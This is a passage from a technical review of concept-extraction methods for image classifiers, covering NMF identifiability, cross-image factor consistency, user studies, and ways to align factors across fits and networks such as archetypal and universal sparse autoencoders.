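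Some differences between fits are harmless. Besides reordering the factors, we can double a basis vector and halve its coefficients without changing the product. In symbols, U and W can become

U′ = UΠD and W′ = WΠD⁻¹,

where Π reorders the columns and D multiplies each one by a positive number. Reordering changes the index, and rescaling changes the coefficients, so a coefficient of 3 for one factor is not necessarily "more" than a coefficient of 2 for another. Neither affects which locations a factor marks. Mathematicians call a factorisation identifiable, or essentially unique, if these are the only changes possible.

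### When NMF has only one answer

For two factors there is an exact rule, which Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, set out along with the reason for it. Suppose the first basis vector, w₁, is positive in every channel where the second, w₂, is positive. Then we can take a small multiple ε of w₂ away from w₁ without making any entry negative, and make up for it in the second factor's coefficients:

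w₁′ = w₁ − εw₂ and u₂′ = u₂ + εu₁.

The product doesn't change, but the first factor now points in a new direction. With w₁ = (2, 1), w₂ = (1, 2) and ε = 0.25, w₁ becomes (1.75, 0.5). The same kind of change can be made with U and W exchanged. Both changes are ruled out only if each basis vector has a channel where it is positive and the other is zero, and each factor has a row that contains it without the other.

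For guitars, that means some rows must show a body without a neck, others must show a neck without a body, and each part must have a channel that doesn't respond to the other part. The four separate locations meet these conditions, so their only two-factor answer has one factor for each part. The pooled rows don't, because both pictures contain both parts, so pooling here removes the zeros that uniqueness depends on.

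Gillis and Rajkó know of no such exact rule for more than two factors, but several conditions guarantee uniqueness. The oldest is separability. The coefficients U are separable if each factor has at least one row that contains only that factor. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the idea came from people who study images taken in many wavelengths. They assume that for each material, some pixel contains only that material, and they call this the pure-pixel assumption. If U and W are both separable, the factorisation is unique. Gillis and Rajkó consider this a strong requirement that most data sets don't meet.

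Donoho and Stodden gave a related guarantee that sets conditions on the pictures. Each part, in each of its positions, must have a pixel that lights up only for it, and the collection must include every possible combination of the parts. Their swimmer images met these conditions except for the torso. In a classifier's activations, channels take the place of pixels. Guitar photographs are unlikely to meet the combination condition, since necks seldom appear without strings.

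A weaker condition, called the sufficiently scattered condition, also guarantees uniqueness if both U and W meet it. We can treat each row of U as an arrow whose coordinates are its coefficients. Separability requires an arrow along every axis. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the weaker condition only requires the arrows to spread widely enough to enclose a round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region. With three factors, no row would have to contain only one factor. It would be enough to have rows that mix two factors in the ratio 3 to 1 without the third, as long as all six such mixtures occur. However, checking the condition is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large tables.

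More rows improve the odds, a point that *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) makes for matrices whose rows are random draws from a suitable continuous distribution. This favours ICE's arrangement, in which 100 photographs supply 4,900 rows. But the gain is probably smaller than that number suggests, because neighbouring locations in one photograph resemble each other far more than random draws do.

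Gillis and Rajkó prove that one basis vector can be unique even when the others are ambiguous. In the guitar example, the neck's basis vector is unique if some location contains only the neck and the channels that don't respond to the neck are varied enough to tell all the other factors apart. The theorem also assumes that the table can't be reproduced with fewer factors. Whether the channels are varied enough can depend on a single channel. In one of their examples, a vector is unique with five channels, but removing one allows another exact factorisation without that vector.

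These theorems concern exact factorisations, whereas 25 factors only approximate a real activation table, so an algorithm can return different answers simply because it stopped at different points. FACE and Language-Anchored Decomposition both use a structured starting point, which helps make a refit on the same data repeatable but does not show that the answer is the only one. Gillis and Rajkó suggest rerunning the algorithm from several starting points to detect non-uniqueness, though they warn that this won't generally find all the solutions. Changing the number of factors can also change the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF rebalances all its basis vectors each time the number increases, while PCA keeps its earlier components and adds one. Factor 1 out of 10 may therefore have little in common with Factor 1 out of 25.

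Bhusal and colleagues say that finding concepts without labels is ill-posed unless the method has some built-in preference among solutions, and they offer FACE's KL term as such a preference. But that term depends only on the product UWᵀ, so it has the same value for both exact guitar factorisations.

### What is provable about finding concepts

Leemann and colleagues asked when any method can be certain to recover the right concepts. They assume that a set of true components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated the pictures, and that the network's activations are a linear mixture of those components. A method identifies them if it is guaranteed to return each one, apart from order and scale. The guarantees they prove or adapt cover four methods:

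| Method | Assumption about the components | Assumption about pictures and network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent, at most one with a bell-shaped distribution | Any mixture that can be undone |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | A small change in each component affects different pixels, and the network responds only to such changes |
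| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | The components' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes differ between at least two pictures |

The first two methods are old, and Leemann and colleagues devised the other two for concepts that depend on each other, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns. DMA suits object parts fairly well because a neck and a body occupy different pixels, but a change in lighting would affect the pixels of both.

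They also give an example where IMA's condition on relative sizes fails. If two components called "left sky" and "right sky" always influence the pixels in the same way, a method could just as well return "upper sky" and "lower sky". Both pairs describe the whole sky, and the data give no reason to choose one over the other.

In synthetic pictures built to satisfy one set of assumptions and violate the other, DMA and IMA either recovered the components perfectly or failed, as the theory predicted. The results were much weaker for a classifier trained on pictures of coloured geometric shapes. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each direction matched one true component, ICA scored 0.65 when the components were uncorrelated and 0.31 when floor and background colour had a moderately strong correlation. With that correlation, DMA scored highest at 0.39, and PCA scored 0.37. Leemann and colleagues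 concede that real images rarely satisfy their assumptions strictly.

None of the four methods is NMF, so these theorems neither support nor refute ICE, CRAFT or FACE. They do show how much a method has to assume before it is guaranteed to find the right concepts without labels. For NMF, the corresponding guarantee depends on U and W having enough entries that are zero or close to it.

### Column number and rank

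"Factor 1" may mean the first column of W or the factor ranked most important. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, use C1 and C2 for the two factors with the highest Sobol indices. C1 is the same basis vector in every picture if the ranking covers the whole class, but it can differ between pictures if each has its own ranking.

The clean guitar fit has one factor for bodies and one for necks. The pooled activations are (2, 1) in the full shot, so if the head gives both channels a weight of 1, the body contributes 2 points and the neck 1. In the close-up, the body contributes 1 and the neck 2. Ranking the factors by contribution within each picture would therefore put the title "Factor 1" on the body map in the full shot and on the neck map in the close-up. After rescaling, these maps are identical to the ones that the blended factor (1, 1) produced earlier, but here the title switches between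 two factors that each mark the same part in both pictures.

Readers can't tell from the maps alone which of these two situations applies, but they could if the column number were printed beside each map. Akash and colleagues call Factor 1 in their guitar comparison "FACE's leading factor", which could describe either situation.

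## How good is the evidence that unnamed factors change their meaning between images?

There is little direct evidence that unnamed factors change their meaning between images. It is mainly one figure in the preprint by Akash and colleagues, which follows a single FACE factor through several photographs of electric guitars. In older experiments with NMF, unnamed factors often kept to one part of an object, at least in images where the factor was strong. That is evidence against a change in meaning, but those experiments tested methods other than FACE, so they don't refute the figure.

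### The guitar figure

In the figure, FACE's Factor 1 highlights a different region in each photograph, while "maple neck" stays on the neck. If Factor 1 is a fixed column of W, this example shows that a factor can lack cross-image consistency, but not how common the problem is. The figure follows only one of the 12,500 FACE factors in the preprint's main ImageNet experiment, which covers 500 classes with 25 factors each.

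Akash and colleagues also made this judgement by eye. They give no count of the photographs in which each map highlighted the neck, and no score for the overlap between a map and a marked part. According to the caption, they fixed the examples in advance by taking the image with the median C-Ins score in each class. That rule picks one picture per class, so it accounts for the guitar and the axolotl that they explain in detail, but not for the other guitars in the comparison or the choice of "maple neck" from a list of 25 phrases. In their supplement, they show more classes and conclude, again from pictures alone, that ICE, CRAFT and FACE often lack consistency across samples.

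It is also unclear whether Factor 1 is a fixed column or the factor that ranks first in each picture. Akash and colleagues write in the preprint that the factor's meaning "cannot be read off the index", which suggests a fixed column. FACE also learns its factors for a whole class, so a class-wide ranking would be the natural choice. However, the comparison appears with explanations of single pictures, where Language-Anchored Decomposition ranks its factors by their importance in that picture. FACE's Factors 1 to 3 appear beside them with shares computed for the same picture, which suggests that they may be ranked per picture too. Akash and colleagues don't explain how FACE's factors were ordered, so answering this would require the code behind the figure.

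If factors were ranked separately for each image, the comparison is unfair. The named maps would all show the same phrase, while the unnamed maps would show whichever unnamed factor ranked first in each image. The top-ranked named factor could also change between images, from "maple neck" in one guitar to "tuning pegs" in the next.

The preprint cites two broad works for the general claim that one index may mark the body in one image and the fretboard in another. They are Lipton's essay on what interpretability means and a survey by Molnar and colleagues of pitfalls in model-agnostic methods. Model-agnostic methods explain a model from its inputs and outputs without factorising its activations, so neither work is likely to contain evidence about NMF factors.

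### NMF maps scored against parts

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) used NMF to find the same part of an object in many images, two years before ICE. The calculation is essentially the same as ICE's, without the importance scores.

They first tried it on iCoseg, a collection of 38 sets of photographs, each set taken on a single occasion. They chose five sets, showing elephants, the Taj Mahal, pyramids, a gymnast and the Statue of Liberty, and marked the parts in every photograph by hand. They then factorised the activations of the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. With one factor, the map covered most of the gymnast's body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The leg factor stayed on her legs even though their position changed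 from picture to picture.

Collins and colleagues turned each map into a yes-or-no mask. They used one threshold per factor for the whole set, so a factor that was faint in a picture could have a blank mask there. This avoids the false peaks that rescaling each picture separately would create. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where mask and part overlap divided by the area that either covers, with pixels pooled across all images. For the elephants with three factors, the scores were 0.46 for the back and head, 0.25 for the torso and 0.21 for the legs.

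The threshold limits how high these scores can go, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor match. It is the 75th percentile of the factor's values, so the masks normally cover about a quarter of all the pixels in a set. A part that fills 5% of the pixels can then score at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20, even if the factor covers it completely in every image.

The scoring is also generous because it assigns each factor whichever parts its masks turn out to cover, and there can be several. A factor that marked the back in some elephants and the head in others could still do well on "back and head", so a score for a combination of parts can hide the switching that the guitar figure is about.

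A second test avoids most of this by using PASCAL-Part, a collection of ordinary photographs with marked parts, in which the animals differ from one picture to the next. For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues computed three factors, looked at the maps for only five images, and gave each factor a label. They then scored those labels on the full sets of roughly 140 images. This is close to a direct test of cross-image consistency, because a label based on five images can score well only if the factor keeps its meaning in the others. The table compares the IoU scores with those of a supervised method.

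| | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: legs | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF maps | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| NMF maps with sharpened outlines | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Supervised part model | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The supervised model had built-in assumptions about the size and symmetry of parts. NMF, which had no part labels, still matched the supervised model on cows' heads but was far behind it on horses' heads. The head scores are the most informative here because a head is a single part rather than a combination.

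An IoU of 0.40 doesn't by itself show whether a factor is steady. A factor that covers the head in every image scores 0.40 if its masks are two and a half times too large. A factor also scores 0.40 if its masks fit the head exactly in 57% of the images and miss it entirely in the rest, provided that all heads are the same size. Collins and colleagues give some reason to favour the first explanation, that the factor is steady but its masks are imprecise. Their factor for aeroplane wheels marked wheels consistently but scored low because the maps are coarse. In the motorbike photographs, two factors seemed to match "wheel", and the maps showed that one marked the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. The part labels were too crude for the scores to reflect this difference.

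The method also failed in some images, and the paper shows a failure for each class it illustrates. How often it worked depended heavily on the class. In a test with a single factor per class, the researchers drew a box around the largest connected region of each map and counted it as a match if its IoU with the true box around the object was above 0.5. The boxes matched in 79% of the cat images and 4% of the chair images, with an average of 43% over 20 classes.

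These results apply only partly to FACE. FACE factorises pooled crops and uses 25 factors, whereas Collins and colleagues got the best agreement with marked parts using three to five factors. They also found clearly lower agreement with ResNet-101 than with the VGG networks, and most experiments with ICE, CRAFT and FACE use ResNets. The PASCAL images also exclude objects that the annotators had flagged as difficult or cut off by the edge of the picture, so the factors were seldom tested on objects with missing parts.

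### Can people recognise a factor in a new image?

Zhang and colleagues tested this for ICE. They showed participants an image with one highlighted region, next to five candidate factors from the same class, each represented by its five prototype pictures, and asked which factor the region belonged to. Each participant practised on five images and was then tested on 15. If a factor marked ears in its prototypes but a paw in the new image, most people would presumably choose wrongly, so accuracy is some evidence of consistency as well as clarity.

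The 157 people who completed the study were in nine groups, one for each combination of three factorisation methods and three settings. So each figure for accuracy or label agreement in the table is based on an average of about 17 people.

| Network and images | Accuracy: NMF | Accuracy: clustering | Accuracy: PCA | Label agreement: NMF | Label agreement: clustering | Label agreement: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
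| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Guessing at random among the five candidates would give 20% accuracy. If we assume that people either recognised the factor or guessed, they recognised the NMF factor in about 68%, 53% and 76% of the trials. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that unnamed factors usually attach to a different region in each image. The candidates were the five highest-weighted factors out of ten, so the result applies mainly to leading factors.

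Several choices, however, make the result look better than it otherwise would. The target images came only from the 10% in which the factor was strongest, so in a class with 50 test images, only five could be used. A factor could pass this test and still change its meaning in the other 45 images, where a user might well encounter it. The averages also exclude participants who scored below 20%, which raises them somewhat.

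The label agreement is weaker evidence. Participants described each candidate in one or two words, which the researchers converted into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Agreement is the average cosine between different participants' vectors. People who write "ear" and "nose" can therefore get a fairly high score while disagreeing about the part, and a score of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of people chose the same word. The score also does little to separate good factors from bad ones. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people matched PCA's factors to regions only 37.8% of the time, yet the labels they gave those factors scored 0.52.

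NMF did not clearly beat clustering on label agreement in any setting. The three methods differed significantly only on the bird images, where NMF and clustering tied at 0.70. NMF's lead over clustering on accuracy was significant only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019).

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's factors with crops instead of highlighted regions. Participants saw five crops from one class, four of which belonged to the same factor, and had to find the one that didn't. The 36 machine-learning experts succeeded 70.2% of the time and the 37 non-experts 61.1%. Guessing would give 20%. With sub-factors, the success rates rose to 74.8% and 67.0%. The improvement was significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18).

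So the crops of a CRAFT factor usually have something visible in common. But this test probably also used a factor's strongest examples, since CRAFT keeps only the top 10% of crops when it splits a factor. And the participants judged isolated crops, so they never saw which part of a whole guitar the factor would mark.

In the binary-choice test, most participants preferred a sub-factor to its parent. This is weaker evidence that the parent changes its meaning between images, because participants could prefer the narrower group even if both were perfectly consistent. For example, if the parent contained all views of a parachute and the sub-factor contained only the canopy, people would put a canopy crop with the other canopies, even though the parent meant "parachute" in every image.

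The guitar figure concerns FACE, the only one of the three methods that its creators had not tested on people. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the KL term affects people's understanding of the factors. One of their examples suggests that FACE's factors may be broader than those of the other two methods. For portraits of people with gray hair, they describe CRAFT's top factor as hair, ICE's as the forehead and FACE's as "facial features". That last label would fit a factor that marked the eyes in one portrait and the mouth in the next.

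### Measuring consistency directly

Counting how often a factor highlights the same part across photographs with labeled parts would answer the question better than a handful of heat maps. For an NMF factor, the researcher would fix W and choose one column before looking at any test image. The researcher would then use a few images, such as the five that Collins and colleagues inspected, to identify the part the factor usually highlights. For every other photograph in which that part is visible, the researcher would compute the coefficients and note which part has the highest one. The score would be the share of these photographs in which the highest coefficient falls on the usual part.

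Suppose a factor seems to mean "neck" in the first few guitar photographs, and 50 more photographs show a neck. If the factor's map peaks on the neck in 35 of them, on the body in 10 and elsewhere in 5, the score is 35/50, or 0.70. Because this score uses only the peak, it is less sensitive than IoU to coarse maps. That matters because each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard picture.

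The score would need a baseline. A map that always peaked in the middle of the picture would often hit the body of the guitar, so a body factor should score higher than that map. Photographs in which the factor is nearly absent would need separate treatment, since the peak of a very faint map means little. The same count would work for "maple neck", except that the phrase would determine the right part in advance.

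In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object to marked parts because they exist for only a few classes, and because scoring against them assumes that every concept corresponds to a part somebody marked. Their own classifier, which calculates its predictions directly from its concepts, had one concept for ships' masts, which were not marked, and one for the blaze on a dog's face, which was finer than any marked part. A factor for stage lights in an electric guitar class would raise the same problem.

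They propose a measure called the C²-score (for concept consistency), which needs no marked parts. It relies on DINOv2, a separate vision network whose features tend to be similar for corresponding parts of different objects. For each image, they average DINOv2's features over the picture, giving more weight to the places that the concept's map highlights. The result is a vector e that summarises what the concept marked there. They then compare these vectors between images:

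consistency = Σ s_I s_J cos(e_I, e_J), summed over all ordered pairs of different images I and J.

Here s_I is the strength of the concept in image I, scaled so that the strengths over all images add up to 1. The final score is the average result over all concepts, minus what a random map would score. Without this subtraction, concepts learned from a single class would score unfairly high, because any two regions of two guitar photographs are likely to have something in common.

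For example, suppose a factor is equally strong in four guitar images, and the cosine is 1 between two necks and 0 between a neck and a body. If the factor marks the neck every time, the sum is 12 × 1/16 = 0.75, the highest value possible with four images. If it marks the body in one image, only 6 of the 12 ordered pairs match, and the sum drops to 0.375. But if the factor is very faint in the image where it marks the body, with a strength of 0.01 against 0.33 in each of the others, the sum is 0.65 out of a possible 0.67. The C²-score therefore falls when a factor switches parts in images where it is strong, but stray peaks where it is weak have little effect.

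The score depends on how well DINOv2 measures similarity. If DINOv2 gave a guitar's neck and headstock nearly the same features, a factor that switched between them would look consistent.

The main evaluations of ICE, CRAFT and FACE include neither kind of score, and Akash and colleagues don't report one for their named factors. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed their score to cover factors learned for one class at a time, as CRAFT's are, and report that their own concepts are more consistent than those of earlier methods. A difference in average scores wouldn't show how often a particular factor switches from one object part to another. PASCAL-Part already marks the parts of 16 kinds of object, so a count like the one described above could begin without new annotation.

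## Can unnamed factors be made comparable without names?

Unnamed factors can largely be made comparable without names. Comparing the explanations of two images requires a factor that refers to the same thing in both, and a name is only one way to ensure this. If Factor 7 marked the neck in every guitar photograph, a reader who had worked this out could use "Factor 7" exactly like "maple neck". Researchers have several ways to keep an index attached to one direction in activation space, but they have had less success in ensuring that the direction stands for one thing.

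### Reusing one basis

The simplest way to make unnamed factors comparable is to fit W once to all the images being compared. ICE, CRAFT and FACE do this for each class. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) does too, fitting six factors to up to 60 images together. With a shared basis, each index always refers to the same direction, but a mixed direction, such as the "body or neck" vector (1, 1) in the earlier guitar example, stays mixed.

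Factor numbers are also comparable only within a single fit. Herdt and Otero Baguer fitted separate bases for two skin tumours that look alike, basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma, and had to compare the factors by eye. Trichoblastoma factors 2 and 3 looked like carcinoma factors 4 and 2, respectively. Fitting both classes together would have given them a common numbering, but the same six factors would have had to cover more material, which makes mixtures more likely.

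To compare classes, they prefer to factorise the difference between them. When they factorised Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two similar dog breeds, separately, the factors for both were mostly noses, eyes and ears, and looked almost the same. They therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two breeds, gave more weight to locations further on the malamute side, and ran NMF on the result. The new malamute factors included grass and what looked like the tops of human heads.

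To check the second reading, they pasted a person into 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Blacking out the same area instead gave 0.342 for "husky" and 0.189 for "malamute", so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the rise. However, the person came from a photograph that the network had classified as a malamute, and other people might have had less effect.

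### Matching factors from separate fits

When two fits already exist, a researcher can compute the cosine similarity between each basis vector in one and each in the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible pairing.

Suppose three channels respond to a guitar's body, neck and strings. The first fit has one factor for each part, and the second has two mixtures. Their cosines are:

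| | Fit 2, Factor 1: (0, 3, 4) | Fit 2, Factor 2: (1, 0, 0) | Fit 2, Factor 3: (4, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 1, Factor 1: (1, 0, 0), body | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fit 1, Factor 2: (0, 1, 0), neck | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit 1, Factor 3: (0, 0, 1), strings | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best pairing joins body with Factor 2, neck with Factor 1 and strings with Factor 3. The cosines total 2.2, or 0.73 per pair. Only the body match is good. Factor 1 of the second fit is closer to strings than to neck, but it is paired with neck because no other factor resembles a neck. Matching each factor of the second fit to its nearest neighbour would raise the average to 0.87, but it would match two factors to body and none to neck. An optimal assignment pairs every factor, so researchers also need a minimum cosine below which they treat a factor as unmatched.

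In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of matching to the plain NMF used in ICE and CRAFT. They refitted NMF, k-means clustering and PCA on different subsets of 1,000 images, for ten ImageNet classes and three networks. On their scale, where lower means more stable, NMF scored 0.14 to 0.17, k-means 0.04 to 0.08, and PCA 0.38 to 0.43. If these are average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine), NMF's matched factors had an average cosine of about 0.83 to 0.86.

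So NMF factors mostly seem to persist when the data change, though an average can hide exceptions. Six factors that match exactly and a seventh with a cosine of 0 would also average 0.86. Vectors without negative entries also tend to have high cosines even when they are unrelated. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75. Real basis vectors contain more zeros, which lowers this baseline, so the cosines between unmatched factors would be worth reporting alongside those between matched ones.

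Even a perfect match between fits would not establish cross-image consistency. The mixed vector (1, 1) could come back unchanged from every refit.

### Constraining the basis so that refits agree

The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers now use instead of NMF because they can handle far more data. An SAE is a small network that reconstructs each activation from a few of its thousands of factors. One layer computes the coefficients and another multiplies them by the basis vectors, so the result still has the form A ≈ UWᵀ. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest coefficients in each row of U and sets the rest to zero.

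Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that two runs of the same SAE on the same data could produce very different factors. In one run, the second most important factor for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in the other, where the closest had a cosine of 0.58. They blame the freedom of the basis vectors, which can point in directions where there are no activations. Their remedy is to build each basis vector out of real activations:

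Wᵀ = PC + Λ.

The rows of C are 32,000 centroids, each the average of a cluster of similar activations. Each row of P contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of PC is a weighted average of centroids. The relaxed archetypal SAE adds Λ, a correction of limited size, and reproduces the activations better than the archetypal SAE, which omits it.

The comparison used DINOv2, with 2,000 factors per method. Stability here is the average cosine similarity between matched factors from runs with different random seeds, so higher is better.

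| Method | Stability | Variance of the activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Basic SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF for activations that can be negative. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the basis vectors, and convex NMF builds the vectors from the data. Both were far more stable than the ordinary SAEs but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. The relaxed archetypal SAE appeared to avoid this trade-off.

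Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for the stability of archetypal runs. Every run starts from the same centroids and the same weights, so the basis vectors of any two runs are identical before training begins. Their agreement after training may therefore be left over from initialisation. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between finished runs, from stabilisation, in which runs that start out different become more alike during training.

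Archetypal SAEs were tested for stabilisation by training them from random starting weights and tracking the average cosine distance from each basis vector in one run to its nearest neighbour in the other. After 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the distance was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE, so the constraint had slowed convergence. These runs used a small language model, and the result may not hold for an image classifier.

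A second objection is that the cosine makes any two centroids look similar if all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. For DINOv2, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.298 between different centroids, which dropped to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove this bias, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

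Using the same initialisation for each fit is useful to someone who only wants Factor 7 to stay the same after a refit, regardless of why it works. But it achieves little more than reusing one W, and it gives no evidence that the classifier's activations support those factors over others.

Another experiment suggests that the archetypal constraint has some value apart from stability. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each method as many factors as the set had objects. They then measured how accurately the best single factor predicted whether an object was present. With ResNet activations, the archetypal SAE reached 96%, semi-NMF 83% and the TopK SAE 82%. If the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the other methods may have separated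 the objects only slightly. Guitar parts are a harder case, because they usually appear together and nobody knows the right number of factors. The constraint also allows mixtures. For example, the average of a body activation (4, 0) and a neck activation (0, 2) is (2, 1), which contains both.

### Comparing factors between networks

Basis vectors from different networks can have different numbers of dimensions, and their channels don't correspond, so the cosine similarity between them is either undefined or meaningless. Coefficients are easier to compare, because two factors that respond to the same thing should have high coefficients on the same images.

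*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents RSVC, a method for comparing two networks' factors without naming them. RSVC extracts ten factors per class from each network with CRAFT's procedure, pools the two sets of image crops, and recomputes all the coefficients with each basis held fixed. For each factor, it then fits a sparse linear rule that predicts one network's coefficients from the other network's activations. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. A score near 1 means the other network contains the information in that factor, even if none of its own factors matches it.

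Researchers tested RSVC on two networks they had trained on photographs of birds. In the first network's training pictures, a pink square appeared on 70% of those showing common eiders, so it was a useful clue. In the second network's, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it was useless. The first network had a factor for the pink square, and its similarity score from the second network was close to zero. Two other factors scored high, as they should if the networks differed mainly in their use of the square.

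A factor with a low similarity score doesn't always matter to the prediction. Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one factor's coefficients at a time with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and ran the classifier head. Lower similarity led to larger changes in the output when the factor was important, but made no difference when it was unimportant.

RSVC also shows that two factors can share the same top images, which are what people usually use to interpret them, while their coefficients are unrelated everywhere else. It therefore also displays the crops where the coefficient predicted from the other network was much too high or much too low. For example, a ResNet-50 factor for the class "barbell" responded to hands lifting a barbell, but the version predicted from ViT-S responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. A reader who saw only the strongest examples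 could easily have missed this difference, and the same limitation applies to the user studies of ICE and CRAFT.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, build the alignment into the training. DINOv2, an image-text model called SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier called ViT each get their own encoder and basis, but all share one set of 6,144 factor indices. At each step, the method picks one network at random, computes coefficients from its activations, and uses them to rebuild the activations of all three:

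A⁽ʲ⁾ ≈ U W⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ for every network j.

Because the same U has to work for every network, Factor 7 in DINOv2 and Factor 7 in ViT are supposed to mean the same thing, but they match only partially. For roughly the first hundred factors, ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, a factor that was active in one network was active in all three 50 to 80% of the time. The overall average was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT. Even a factor that is active in all three can differ in content. One factor marked brown grass in photographs, but when the researchers generated images to maximize it, some networks' images also contained birds.

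A shared index may also change which factors appear. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared factors with those of SAEs trained on one network alone, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They matched 38% of the factors for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They take these low figures as a sign that joint training finds factors that separate training may miss. Some of the missing matches could be due to ordinary variation between runs, since two TopK SAEs for the same network agreed poorly in the earlier experiment.

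### Factors built from whole segments

A stable factor is of little use to a reader who can't tell what it shows. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method designed to make factors easier to recognise. It adapts *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), in which a concept is a small set of directions instead of a single basis vector. MCD finds these directions by clustering activations, then compares new images with the fixed sets.

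HU-MCD cuts each picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. A region usually follows the edge of a wing, for example, whereas a heat map on a coarse grid can cover both the wing and the sky behind it. HU-MCD then runs the classifier on each region, masking out the rest of the picture at each layer, which avoids the artificial fill that ACE puts around its segments. Finally, it clusters the activations and summarises each cluster by its main directions.

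Grobrügge and colleagues tested this with 41 participants and ten ImageNet classes. In the main task, which Zhang and colleagues had used for ICE, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five candidates, here with ten examples each. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
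| Concepts recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognised and described differently from the others shown | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

MCD's results show why recognising concepts isn't enough. Participants recognised half of its concepts but often couldn't tell them apart, because several concepts of the same class looked alike.

The study included neither ICE nor CRAFT, so it doesn't show that segments beat NMF. ICE's 74.4% in the earlier study isn't directly comparable, because the classes and numbers of examples differed and Grobrügge and colleagues let participants choose up to three candidates or none. The segments also bring in human judgement without using words, because the Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people had checked or drawn. If a classifier relies on something that crosses segment boundaries, such as a texture shared by a dog and its blanket, HU-MCD may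 divide it between several concepts.

### The work left to the reader

With all of these methods, someone still has to look at examples and decide what each factor represents. A factor that keeps its meaning across pictures needs only one such decision, so explaining 100 guitar photographs with the same three factors takes three. It takes up to 300 if the factors change their meaning from picture to picture.

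Some factors are hard to identify even after careful inspection. Herdt and Otero Baguer call one of their six husky factors "unclear" and guess that it shows fur. In the HU-MCD study, participants failed to recognise about a third of the concepts. A language model can do some of the inspection. When Kondapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-4o two collages of barbell crops, its description resembled their own. But GPT-4o had only the same crops to work from, so it also lacked any information the crops didn't show.

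It can be hard to tell from crops alone what a factor represents. In the crops for three of the carcinoma factors, Herdt and Otero Baguer saw only islands of tumour cells. They then generated images to match the same basis vectors and saw the edges of the islands, each facing a particular way. Someone with only the crops could have labelled all three factors "tumour island" and used that label consistently, without learning that the network was responding to the edges.

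## What other ways are there to attach words to what a classifier uses?

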